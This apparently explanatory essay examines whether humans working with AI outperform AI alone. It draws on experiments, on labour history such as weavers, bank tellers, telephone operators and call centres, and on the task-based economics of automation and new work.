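# Does a human working with a machine outperform the machine alone? The evidence for human-AI complementarity

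## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems achieve more together than either achieves alone. Many economists, executives and technologists treat it as a general rule that technology plus a human beats technology alone. They point out that machines have taken over one kind of work after another for two centuries, while most people went on earning a living. McCure (2026) states the current version in the title *Why Human+AI collaboration beats AI-only automation*. The rule matters more now because of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of cognitive work and which people can apply to new tasks as they arise. A loom or a pocket calculator left most other work untouched, but it is harder to predict what work general-purpose AI will leave for people.

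People who defend the rule often mean several things by it at once. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson did so in Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek. He described Cresta, whose software advises call-centre operators during calls, for instance by reminding them of a related product. He said that operators with the software could handle a broader range of questions and that their customers were happier. He also made the larger claim that the combination did much better than either the machine or the human alone. He held, too, that technology which helps workers in this way can raise wages, and that people deal with unusual cases better than machines "for now". Any one of these statements could be true while the others are false.

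### Four claims and their tests

The least demanding claim is augmentation, which means that a person with the machine does better than the person alone. To test it fairly, researchers would give the machine to some people at random, withhold it from others, and compare their work. The claim fails if the people with the machine do no better, or do worse because they follow bad advice. A spelling checker would pass this test, but that wouldn't show that the best spelling will continue to come from people and machines working together.

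Synergy is a stricter standard than augmentation. A person with the machine must do better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) argue in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that most people mean synergy when they talk about the promise of human-AI systems, since otherwise they would just use the better of the two. A test for synergy must measure the person, the machine and the pair on the same kind of work. A trial that doesn't test the machine alone cannot confirm synergy, however much the machine helped. The choice of machine also matters, because a team that beats last year's model may lose to this year's. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that measured all three and found augmentation on average but no synergy. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate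 how well their existing systems work, and recommends that they run the three-way comparison themselves.

Augmentation is still the right thing to measure when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. A person will be doing the work anyway, so the useful question is whether the machine improves it.

Economic complementarity is the claim that more or better machines raise the market value of an hour of human work. Testing it requires data on wages, hours and hiring, which an experiment on a single team can't supply. The claim gains support if pay and employment rise where machines spread, relative to similar work where they haven't, and loses support if cheaper machines push pay or hours down. It also has to specify which workers it covers, because labour as a whole can gain while one trade collapses.

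The last claim is a forecast that augmentation, synergy or economic complementarity will endure as machines improve. Current measurements can't confirm it. The best support would be a cause that continues to produce the benefit however good the machines get. A decline in the human contribution in one field after another would count against it.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 1,000 cases. The person gets 70% right and the machine gets 90% right. When they work together, with the person making the final choice, they get 85% right.

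Together, the person and the machine got 850 answers right. That is 150 more than the person alone, so there is augmentation, but 50 fewer than the machine alone, so there is no synergy. This can happen if the person catches 40 of the machine's 100 mistakes but also overrules it in 90 cases where it was right. The 40 corrections would be a real contribution, but the 90 lost answers would outweigh them, taking the total from 900 to 850.

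The numbers in that example are invented, but real experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The same researchers used the same design to have people classify images of birds, with an AI that was also 73% accurate. People alone scored 81% and the pair 90%, which is synergy by nine points. The pair beat unaided people in both experiments, so a manager who made only that comparison would have called both projects a success.

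An employer who cared only about accuracy would let the machine judge the 1,000 cases alone, but few employers care only about accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that the researchers measured, and a human-machine pair that is less accurate than the machine alone may be better in some way that was not measured. For example, a patient or a court may want a person who can be held accountable for the decision.

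We can't infer anything about wages from the scores of 70, 90 and 85 alone. We would also need to know what the machine costs, how many cases need judging, how many people can do the work, and what else those people do in their jobs.

### Tasks, jobs and pay

The other work people do in their jobs is often the most important of these. A task is a unit of work within a job, and most jobs include many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* uses radiology to illustrate the difference. Reading a scan is one task, but a radiologist also checks the finding against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is, tells people about it and signs the report.

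About ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals had enough radiologists and that people should stop training new ones, because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, yet radiologists are in higher demand than when Hinton spoke. Part of the reason is an ageing population, so the demand does not prove that AI made radiologists more valuable. Still, Hinton's forecast shows that someone can foresee the spread of a technology and misjudge a job by treating one task as the whole job.

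The terms complement and substitute also describe the goods people buy. Petrol is a complement to cars because people who buy cars want more petrol. Tea is a substitute for coffee because some people buy less coffee when tea gets cheaper. A machine can likewise be a complement to labour or a substitute for it. When machines that substitute for workers get cheaper, demand for those workers' labour falls. Brynjolfsson gives the shovel and the bulldozer as examples of complements, because they let a person do more work without replacing that person. The bulldozer is a less clear example than he suggests, because it makes its driver's hour more valuable but also replaces a gang of people with shovels. Whether a machine is a complement or a substitute therefore depends on whose labour we mean.

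Synergy does not guarantee anyone a job. Suppose ten people each judge 100 cases a day, and a new system lets one person supervise all 1,000. The person alone gets 70% right and the machine alone gets 90%, but together they get 95%, which is clear synergy. If there are still only 1,000 cases a day, the other nine people are no longer needed for this work.

Jobs can also grow without any synergy. A service might take ten hours of human work per order and sell 1,000 orders a year, for a total of 10,000 hours. A machine then takes over five of the ten hours and does that part so well that no person can improve on it. If sales stay the same, the hours of human work fall by half. But the service is now cheaper, so sales may rise. Above 2,000 orders, people work more hours on the service than they did before the machine arrived, and at 3,000 orders they work 15,000 hours.

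Brynjolfsson gives the example of air travel. Jet engines made flying cheaper, but people now spend more on it in total than they did in the 1950s, because the number of trips grew faster than the price fell. Economists call such demand elastic. More spending does not necessarily mean more work for people, since an airline can spend the money on aircraft. Still, the example helps explain why Brynjolfsson lists six influences on whether a technology raises or lowers wages. Only two of them, substitution and complementarity, concern the machine's direct effect on the worker. The other four are how spending responds to lower prices, what people buy as they grow richer, how willing they are to work at a given wage, and how firms reorganise around the new tool.

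### From symbiosis to racing with machines

Few people had seen a computer when *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people and computers could think in partnership. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, based the idea partly on a study of himself. For part of 1957, he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as devoted to work. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted from them. He knew that one subject made a poor sample, but the result suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results, and step in when something very improbable happened. Computers would do the clerical work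 between decisions.

In his summary, Licklider predicted augmentation, meaning that the partners would perform intellectual operations much more effectively than "man alone" can. He also thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then regarded as their own, and he saw no point in arguing with AI enthusiasts about "dominance in the distant future". Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances.

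Licklider's account, the most famous early statement of the partnership idea, treats the partnership as a temporary phase. A study group looking at the future needs of the US Air Force had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also limited the human role, writing that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years".

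Licklider also described some large control systems of his day in which the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He declined to call this symbiosis. The presence of people in a system is therefore poor evidence that the system is a partnership.

Douglas Engelbart, of the Stanford Research Institute, focused on human capability. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) counted augmentation as a success if a person understood a problem sooner or better, or found solutions where previously they could find none. Each criterion compares a person with the same person before augmentation. Engelbart treated people and their tools, language, methods and training as one system. He regarded anyone who functions well in modern society as considerably augmented already, so even the "person alone" in an experiment has the help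 of education and simple tools such as a pencil.

He also saw that a single tool could change the whole method of work. He imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copied any line of text the writer ran it over. Copying is a small part of writing, but a writer who can rearrange a draft in minutes will plan differently and attempt more complicated arguments. Most of the stylus's effect would come from these changes rather than from the tasks it took over.

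Half a century later, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) turned the idea into advice in *Race Against The Machine*, telling workers and firms "not to compete against machines but to compete with machines". American companies had resumed buying equipment after a recession but had not resumed hiring. In a talk the next year, *The key to growth?*, Brynjolfsson (2013) presented computers as teammates. By then Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, had claimed that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats a strong computer.

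Brynjolfsson and McAfee based their advice on the argument that people are strongest where computers are weak, because computers lack intuition and creativity and get lost even a little outside a predefined domain. That was a fair description in 2012, but it does not fit a system that can both draft contracts and repair software. They had seen such descriptions age quickly, and they titled one section "Where People Still Win (at Least for Now)". Two other economists, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, had named driving in traffic as something computers could not take over, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee judged a few years later that engineers had largely met the challenge.

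### A record and a reason

The rule has so far held for whole economies. Brynjolfsson estimates that average pay is about 50 times what it was a couple of hundred years ago, and credits the technology people work with. In August 2026 he still saw "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which relays a Washington Post interview, though AI is likely to affect entry-level jobs. Predictions of the opposite have done badly. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

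How reassuring this record is depends on what produced it. One explanation has barely changed from Licklider to Brynjolfsson. Licklider assigned people the very improbable situations. Brynjolfsson said 62 years later that in a typical occupation a few tasks come up constantly and many others come up rarely, and that machines learn the common ones but do poorly on the rest. That this explanation has lasted through six decades of computing counts in its favor, but it describes what machines could not yet do. If that is why people kept their jobs, the record offers little assurance about a machine that can handle the rare cases too.

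Other explanations for complementarity might still hold as machines improve. Customers and courts may go on wanting a person to answer for certain decisions, or people may use the money they save on cheap goods to buy things they prefer to get from each other. Anyone who claims that complementarity must continue, not just that it has so far, needs a cause like these and some evidence that it is strong enough to sustain complementarity.

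Licklider expected people and computers to work together for an interim period, and he tentatively allowed 15 years for it, based on an Air Force group's date of 1980. They went on working together for decades longer. He expected the interim to end because machines might come to do most kinds of thinking better than people, and the missed date has no bearing on whether they will.

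## What happened to workers whose trades were mechanised?

Brynjolfsson estimates that average pay across all workers has risen about 50-fold over two centuries, but individual trades fared very differently. Some grew alongside their machines for a century, some grew for a few decades and then shrank, and some lost most of their jobs very quickly. Most of the difference comes from how much of the work the machine took over, how much more people bought as the price fell, and whether a later machine took over the remaining work.

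### How much demand has to grow

When a machine halves the labour needed to make each unit, sales must double to keep the amount of human work the same. If a new loom does this at a mill that sells 10,000 yards of cloth a week, the mill has to sell 20,000 yards a week to keep all its weavers.

Whether mills can sell twice as much cloth depends partly on how far the price falls. If weavers' wages were the only cost, the price would halve, from 10 pence to 5, and mills would sell twice as much if people kept spending the same total on cloth. But mills also pay for yarn, buildings and machines. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only a quarter, to 7.5 pence, and people must spend 50% more in total to buy twice as much.

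In the simplest model of demand, multiplying the price by p multiplies the quantity sold by p to the power −e, where e is the elasticity of demand. Halving the price doubles sales if e is 1, but cutting it by a quarter doubles them only if e is about 2.4. So the smaller the share of wages in the price, the more elastic demand must be for cheaper goods to save the workers' jobs.

The sales growth needed to keep everyone employed also rises steeply as machines take more of the work. Sales must rise tenfold if a machine removes 90% of the labour, and 50-fold if it removes 98%. If it removes all the labour, no amount of extra sales gives anyone work in that trade.

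### Spinners and handloom weavers

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning machine, the mule, cut that to 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules cut it to 300 by about 1795. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) traces how this affected British cotton workers.

Spinning machines put some home spinners out of work, and workers rioted against the machines in 1779. But the cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, mostly at home. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. Historians call the years from about 1780 to 1800 the golden age of weaving. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, handloom weavers earned twice as much as factory workers before the power loom spread. The spinning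 machines were an economic complement to weavers because cheap yarn raised the value of an hour's weaving.

Factory owners then mechanised weaving too. Power looms spread during the 1810s, and handloom weavers' wages, adjusted for prices, more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Within a few decades, several hundred thousand well-paid weavers had lost their trade to a smaller number of power-loom workers on lower wages. Power looms may not have caused the whole fall in pay, because handloom weaving was so easy to enter that it could also become overcrowded.

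Handloom weavers suffered despite ample demand for cloth. By the mid-1810s, cotton made up 42% of the value of British exports. A handloom weaver contributed nothing to cloth made on a power loom, so higher sales of factory cloth brought him no work.

Weavers also had few other trades to turn to. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new kinds of work became widespread in Britain only after about 1850. A weaver who was 30 when wages began to fall in 1806 would have been 74 by then. They add that weavers had no legal right to bargain together, and that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, so workers had little power to claim a share of what the machines produced.

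### Power-loom weavers

Power-loom weavers worked in a growing trade. A power loom moved the shuttle by itself, but someone still had to refill the shuttle, watch for broken threads and mend them. Over the nineteenth century, the amount of cloth a weaver produced in an hour increased about 50-fold, so each yard took 98% less labour. Roughly a quarter of the increase came from each weaver tending more looms.

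Tending several looms at once took skill. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, the economist James Bessen (2008) used an engineering model of the loom and records of the major inventions to work out why output per worker grew. Labour-saving improvements in technique explained almost all of the growth, and much of the saving came from what weavers learned rather than from inventions. Mill owners' purchases of more machines as wages rose explained little. In this case, the work that remained for people became more productive as the looms improved, as proponents of complementarity would expect.

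In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) examined two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries. Jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more before further productivity gains began to reduce employment. While textile mills were adding jobs, their output must have grown even faster than output per worker. Bessen attributes the change to demand, which was highly elastic at first and then became less so. This makes sense for cloth, because people who own very few clothes buy many more when cloth gets cheap, but people with full wardrobes spend most of the saving on something else.

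The textile jobs therefore disappeared because customers no longer bought enough extra cloth to offset the labour that mills saved. Mills kept saving labour as they had for a century, with no sudden improvement in the machinery. A study that measured only how well weavers and looms worked together would have missed the cause of the decline.

### Bank tellers

Cash machines took over handing out money, which had been a large part of a bank teller's work. Yet *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) shows that the number of tellers held steady and even rose slightly as the machines spread through the United States. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2015) drew attention to this finding.

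Cash machines let banks run each branch with fewer tellers, and the number per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. But this made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40% over the same period. If tellers per branch fall by exactly a third, banks need 50% more branches to employ the same number of tellers, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Deregulation also contributed to this growth by making it easier for banks to open branches. Under the old rules, cash machines might well have reduced the number of teller jobs from the start.

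Bessen describes how tellers came to handle less cash and spend more time getting to know customers, to whom they could then sell the bank's more profitable services. The cash machine could not do these things, so tellers seemed to have a lasting role.

But customers had to come into the branch for that, and they gradually stopped coming once they could move money and deposit cheques on their phones. Teller employment has fallen heavily over roughly the past 15 years. Phones seem to have done far more than cash machines to cause this, because they removed much of the reason to have a branch, while cash machines had taken over one task and made branches cheaper. In March 2015, the same month that Bessen's article appeared, another economics blog, econlife (2015), noted that the number of branches had fallen to a ten-year low and that there were fewer tellers.

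### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators in American cities connected calls by hand, plugging a wire into a board to join the two lines. By the 1920s the industry was connecting more than 65 million calls a day. Its largest company, AT&T, was also the country's largest employer, and about half of its staff were operators. Manual switching became harder to manage as the network grew, because every new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one. In 1917 AT&T's engineers began to recommend dial telephones for large cities. The caller turned the dial, and machinery at the exchange made the connection.

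In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used company archives and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers to date each city's switch to dial. They compared 261 smaller cities that switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that did not. The timing was partly chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town 10 miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

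National employment changed more slowly, because the network was still growing and many cities had not yet switched. The census counts that Feigenbaum and Gross compiled also include operators who ran private switchboards for hotels, hospitals and other employers:

| Year | Operators at telephone companies | Operators at private switchboards | Share of telephone-company operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 |
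|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

The total number of operators at telephone companies fell by only 16% in the 1930s, but the number from the group that had supplied most of them dropped from about 108,000 to 42,000.

To find out what became of the women who lost their jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace them through changes of surname at marriage. They used family trees compiled online to find about 27,000 operators in the next census, ten years later. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. Operators in cities that had switched to dial service were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate.

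Older women lost the most, since more of them had made a career of the job. Among those who had been over 25, the switch reduced the share still working at all by about seven percentage points. It also pushed women who kept working into occupations that paid about 5% less. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had work a year later, 18 of them back with the telephone company. Many of the 78 had been unemployed in between and earned less afterwards.

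Young women who entered the labour market later did much better. The lost operator jobs amounted to nearly 2% of young women's employment in a typical city, yet the share of young women in work barely changed. More of them became waitresses, typists and secretaries. This result is less certain than the others, because the 90% confidence interval just includes a loss as large as the number of operator jobs. The later entrants also worked in occupations that paid about 1% less on average. Still, the losses fell mainly on women who already had the job, and an average across all women would hide most of them.

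Growing demand for cloth had kept power-loom weavers in work, but growing demand for telephone calls could not do the same for operators, because a dial exchange needed nobody to connect a local call. Feigenbaum and Gross also conclude that dial equipment raised productivity only slightly, which left little room for lower prices to stimulate demand. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies, but companies preferred experienced operators for these harder tasks, and there were few openings for school-leavers. Later, callers dialled most long-distance calls themselves too.

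The later entrants found work because other employers wanted to hire them, and much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. This recovery depends on the rest of the economy, and it was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

### Call centres

In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the firm's data, which cover 70 quarters since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the eight most recent quarters. The latest fall was the steepest.

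The Philippines is one of the outsourcing industry's main centres. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the country's outsourcing association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related services in 2025, about 60,000 (nearly 4%) more than the year before.

Both counts may be right. The worldwide decline began in high-income countries, and companies there could be cutting jobs overall while moving some of the remaining ones abroad. AI may help them do so. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily as language becomes less of a barrier. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, so the two counts cover different periods.

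The Philippine industry seems to expect slower hiring. Its association has cut its 2028 target for the whole outsourcing sector from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reported in July that export revenue was still rising while employment growth slowed. In September the association's outgoing president said that its strategy had shifted from adding workers towards AI skills and higher-value work, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). This doesn't prove that AI is responsible. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, thinks the lower target partly corrects an ambitious forecast, and adds that American proposals to bring call centres home could also discourage hiring.

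Revelio Labs has somewhat better evidence about the cause. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in step with other office employment, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slump would not explain that gap, though changes specific to call centres, such as companies moving them between countries, might explain part of it.

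The future of these jobs depends on whether the AI helps workers resolve problems or resolves them alone. The Straits Times cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems that each worker resolved per hour by 15%. That reduces the labour per problem by about 13%, so the total amount of work would stay the same if the number of problems also rose by 15%. A chatbot that handles a problem from start to finish removes the need for a worker, much as the telephone dial removed the need for an operator to connect a call.

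Companies may offer more support when it becomes cheaper, but customers mostly get in touch because something has gone wrong, and lower support costs are unlikely to double the number of problems they have. Demand for customer service therefore looks less elastic than demand for cloth was when most people owned few clothes. The head of TaskUs, a large call-centre operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

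Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it studied moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. This resembles what happened to the telephone operators, although it is too early to compare the two groups after ten years.

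### Which trades people remember

Economists have wrongly generalised from a surviving trade before. After 1779, protests against spinning machines died down because the growth of weaving absorbed the displaced spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote that this example led many economists of the day to expect machinery to be just as painless everywhere. In 1819 David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". By then, handloom weavers' wages had been falling for more than a decade. Two years later, Ricardo added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind.

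Bank tellers are a similar example in the debate over computers. A Brookings article, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, pointed out that tellers and branches still existed decades after the cash machine arrived, and that the United States had 18% more branches in 2017 than in 2000. But a branch can stay open with fewer tellers, so the number of branches is poor evidence about teller jobs.

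Trades that survived mechanisation are easier to find because they still have workers to interview and associations that publish their numbers. When a trade disappears, the people who could describe its decline disperse and eventually die, and historians have to reconstruct it from census forms and old newspapers. Someone looking for examples of people working with machines will therefore mostly find cases in which people kept their jobs.

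Sceptics can choose convenient cases too. Handloom weavers are famous because their ruin was so severe, and researchers study telephone operators because their jobs ended abruptly and left good records. A handful of trades can show how jobs survive or disappear, but not how often each happens. To measure that, researchers would have to list every occupation at some starting date and follow them all.

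When an account ends matters as much as which trade it covers. In 1930, a writer could have cited telephone operators, as others later cited bank tellers, as an example of employment growing despite automation. Nearly a third of the telephones in AT&T's network already had automatic switching, yet telephone companies employed 182,000 operators, more than in any earlier census.

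## Why has demand for human labour survived automation so far?

In 1900, 41% of American workers worked in agriculture, compared with 2% in 2000. Machinery accounts for much of that change, yet the share of Americans in paid work rose over the century and unemployment showed no long-run increase. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, by the MIT economist David Autor (2015), argues that this should surprise us, since most workplace machines exist to save labour and people keep inventing more of them. The histories of single trades don't explain why total employment held up. Cheap cloth kept power-loom weavers in work for decades, but cheap food did not keep farmhands on the land, because people with enough to eat spend the money they save on other things. Employment could hold up only if employers in other industries hired the farmhands or their children.

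Automation's effect on the demand for labour was already a political question in the 1960s. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to examine whether productivity was rising so fast that it might outstrip the demand for labour. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". But it was worried enough about the lost jobs to recommend a guaranteed minimum income for every family and government employment for people who could not find other work.

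### A model built from tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have developed the most widely used account of how an economy can lose jobs to automation and still have work for people. It starts from tasks rather than whole jobs or industries. In the simplest version, the economy's output requires 100 tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each. People do 60 and machines do the other 40, so workers receive 60% of national income and the owners of the machines receive 40%. The workers' part is called the labour share, and here it equals the fraction of tasks that people do.

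In symbols, the tasks lie along a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks below a point I and people do those above it, so the labour share is N − I. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker:

wage = (N − I) × (output ÷ number of workers)

When machines take over tasks from people, labour's share of income falls. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. But firms automate because it is cheaper, so output per worker rises, which increases demand for the tasks people still do. This is the productivity effect, and wages rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

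Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks and earn 60% of output per worker. If output per worker is 100, the wage is 60. Machines then take over six more tasks, leaving people with 54. Output per worker must now rise by more than 11% for the wage to go up. If it rises by 20%, the wage is 54% of 120, or 64.8. If it rises by only 5%, the wage drops to 56.7. Machines therefore hurt workers most when they are just good enough to replace them and save hardly any money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". The telephone dial may have been one, since Feigenbaum and Gross concluded that it raised productivity only slightly.

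New tasks can shift work back to people. Suppose six new tasks appear that people do better than machines, and six tasks that machines were doing become obsolete. People again do 60 tasks out of 100. If output per worker stays at 105, the wage rises from 56.7 to 63. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they show that new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, whereas automation guarantees neither increase.

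They also estimated the size of these effects in the United States from data on individual industries. An industry's labour share can change because wages and machine prices move relative to each other, or because people do a larger or smaller part of the work. They estimated the effect of relative prices and attributed the rest of the change to the division of work. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, displacement sped up to about 0.70% a year while reinstatement slowed to about 0.35%. Over those 30 years, the gap of 0.35% a year adds up to a loss of about 10% in the demand for labour. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it offset less of the loss.

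These estimates are indirect. If an industry automates some tasks and adds others in the same few years, the estimates capture only the net change, so the true effects in both directions are probably larger. The method could also count other changes as automation. Autor notes that trade grew, firms moved production abroad and unions weakened after about 1980, and any of these might have reduced workers' share of income without a machine taking over a task.

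### Why the remaining work became more valuable

Autor illustrates the productivity effect with a model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In that model, a product fails if any one step in making it fails. Suppose there are ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time. Only about 35% of the products work. If the person responsible for the last step improves from 90% to 99%, the success rate rises by 3.5 percentage points. If machines have already brought the other nine steps up to 99%, the same improvement raises the success rate by 8.2 points, so it is worth more than twice as much.

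Economic complementarity requires only that a product still needs the step a person does. The person and the machines don't have to cooperate. If a machine can do that step as well, the machine's reliability becomes more valuable instead of the person's.

Workers don't always keep the gain when machines make their work more valuable. If many others can do the same work, they will enter the trade and hold wages down. Autor cites research on American estate agents, whose commissions rose along with house prices. So many people became agents that average earnings did not rise. Handloom weavers had a similar problem, because almost anyone could learn to weave.

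Demand for labour also depends on people spending the gains from automation. When cars replaced horses in the 1920s, blacksmiths and stable hands lost work, but roadside motels and fast-food restaurants opened to serve drivers. People who became richer also bought more restaurant meals, haircuts and cleaning, which machines had done little to change. So far, people's wants have kept pace with their incomes. Autor calculates that an average American worker in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but most people preferred to work longer and buy more.

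### Jobs without a name in 1940

Evidence for new tasks is harder to collect, because official statistics sort workers into a few hundred broad occupations that change slowly. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a more detailed record, the books of about 30,000 job titles that US Census Bureau staff use to classify people's descriptions of their own jobs. When staff repeatedly see a title that fits nothing on the list, they tell their managers, who decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add.

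The researchers compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018. They used software to find new titles, then removed by hand those that only reworded old ones. For example, they excluded "software applications developer" because "software developer" was already listed. They kept titles including airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010. Others, such as tattooer in 1950 and sommelier in 2010, had little to do with technology.

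They estimate that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. These figures are the best direct evidence that new kinds of work for people keep appearing, but they are inexact because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title. The researchers assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles in an occupation, so if 80 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 40% of its workers as doing new work. When they checked this assumption against the complete 1940 census, occupations with more new titles did have more people in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the 60% may be too high.

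A new job title doesn't always mean a new activity. Restaurants employed people to choose wine long before 2010, but too few for the census to list separately. The Census Bureau also rarely deletes old titles, so its lists of titles can't show how much work disappeared.

To find out where the new titles came from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They classed patents that resemble the tasks workers perform as automation, such as a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine. They classed patents that resemble what an occupation produces as augmentation, such as a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, which gives nail technicians something more to sell. Augmentation here means that an invention raises the value of an occupation's output. They did not measure whether individual workers performed better.

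New job titles appeared mostly in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict them. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The same occupations tend to attract both kinds of invention, so the contrast is fairly strong evidence that the kind of invention matters. A test for cause and effect, which used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, gave similar results. New titles also respond to demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed their appearance in the affected occupations, and changes in the age of the population sped it up in others.

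*New Frontiers* found signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not strengthened to match. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from quite different data. *New Frontiers* also shows that between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, for people without a college education, in low-paid personal and health services. A displaced factory worker can therefore find new work and still be worse off.

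### Knowing more than we can tell

New tasks only help people if machines can't do them straight away. Autor argues that machines couldn't because a programmer must understand every step of a task and write it down before a computer can do it, and people do many things without being able to explain how. He calls this limit on automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "We know more than we can tell". Autor's examples are breaking an egg over a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse, writing a persuasive paragraph and developing a hypothesis.

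If this argument is right, computers should replace jobs such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, which follow rules that someone can write down and mostly paid middling wages. Professional work needs judgement, and cleaning or caring for people needs physical adaptability, so jobs should grow at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrink in the middle. Employment has shifted in this way. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. The middle-wage share of employment also fell between 1993 and 2010 in all 16 European countries for which Autor reports figures. One government's policies are unlikely to have caused a decline in so many countries.

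Polanyi's paradox explains a good deal about computers up to about 2012, but it applies only when a programmer has to write down the rules. A machine learning system can pick up patterns from examples, even if nobody has put those patterns into words. Autor acknowledged in 2015 that machine learning was an exception, but still thought the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense were "immense". Language models have since learned to write persuasive paragraphs and suggest hypotheses. In the bird experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was less accurate than people but still capable. Breaking the egg also needs a capable robot hand, which is a separate engineering problem.

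Tacit knowledge may still protect some workers for a different reason. Machines can learn unspoken rules only from data that contain traces of them. An experienced manager may know which supplier always delivers late, even though the firm has never recorded it. That advantage could last for years, but firms can reduce it by recording more.

### Did machines always favour skilled workers?

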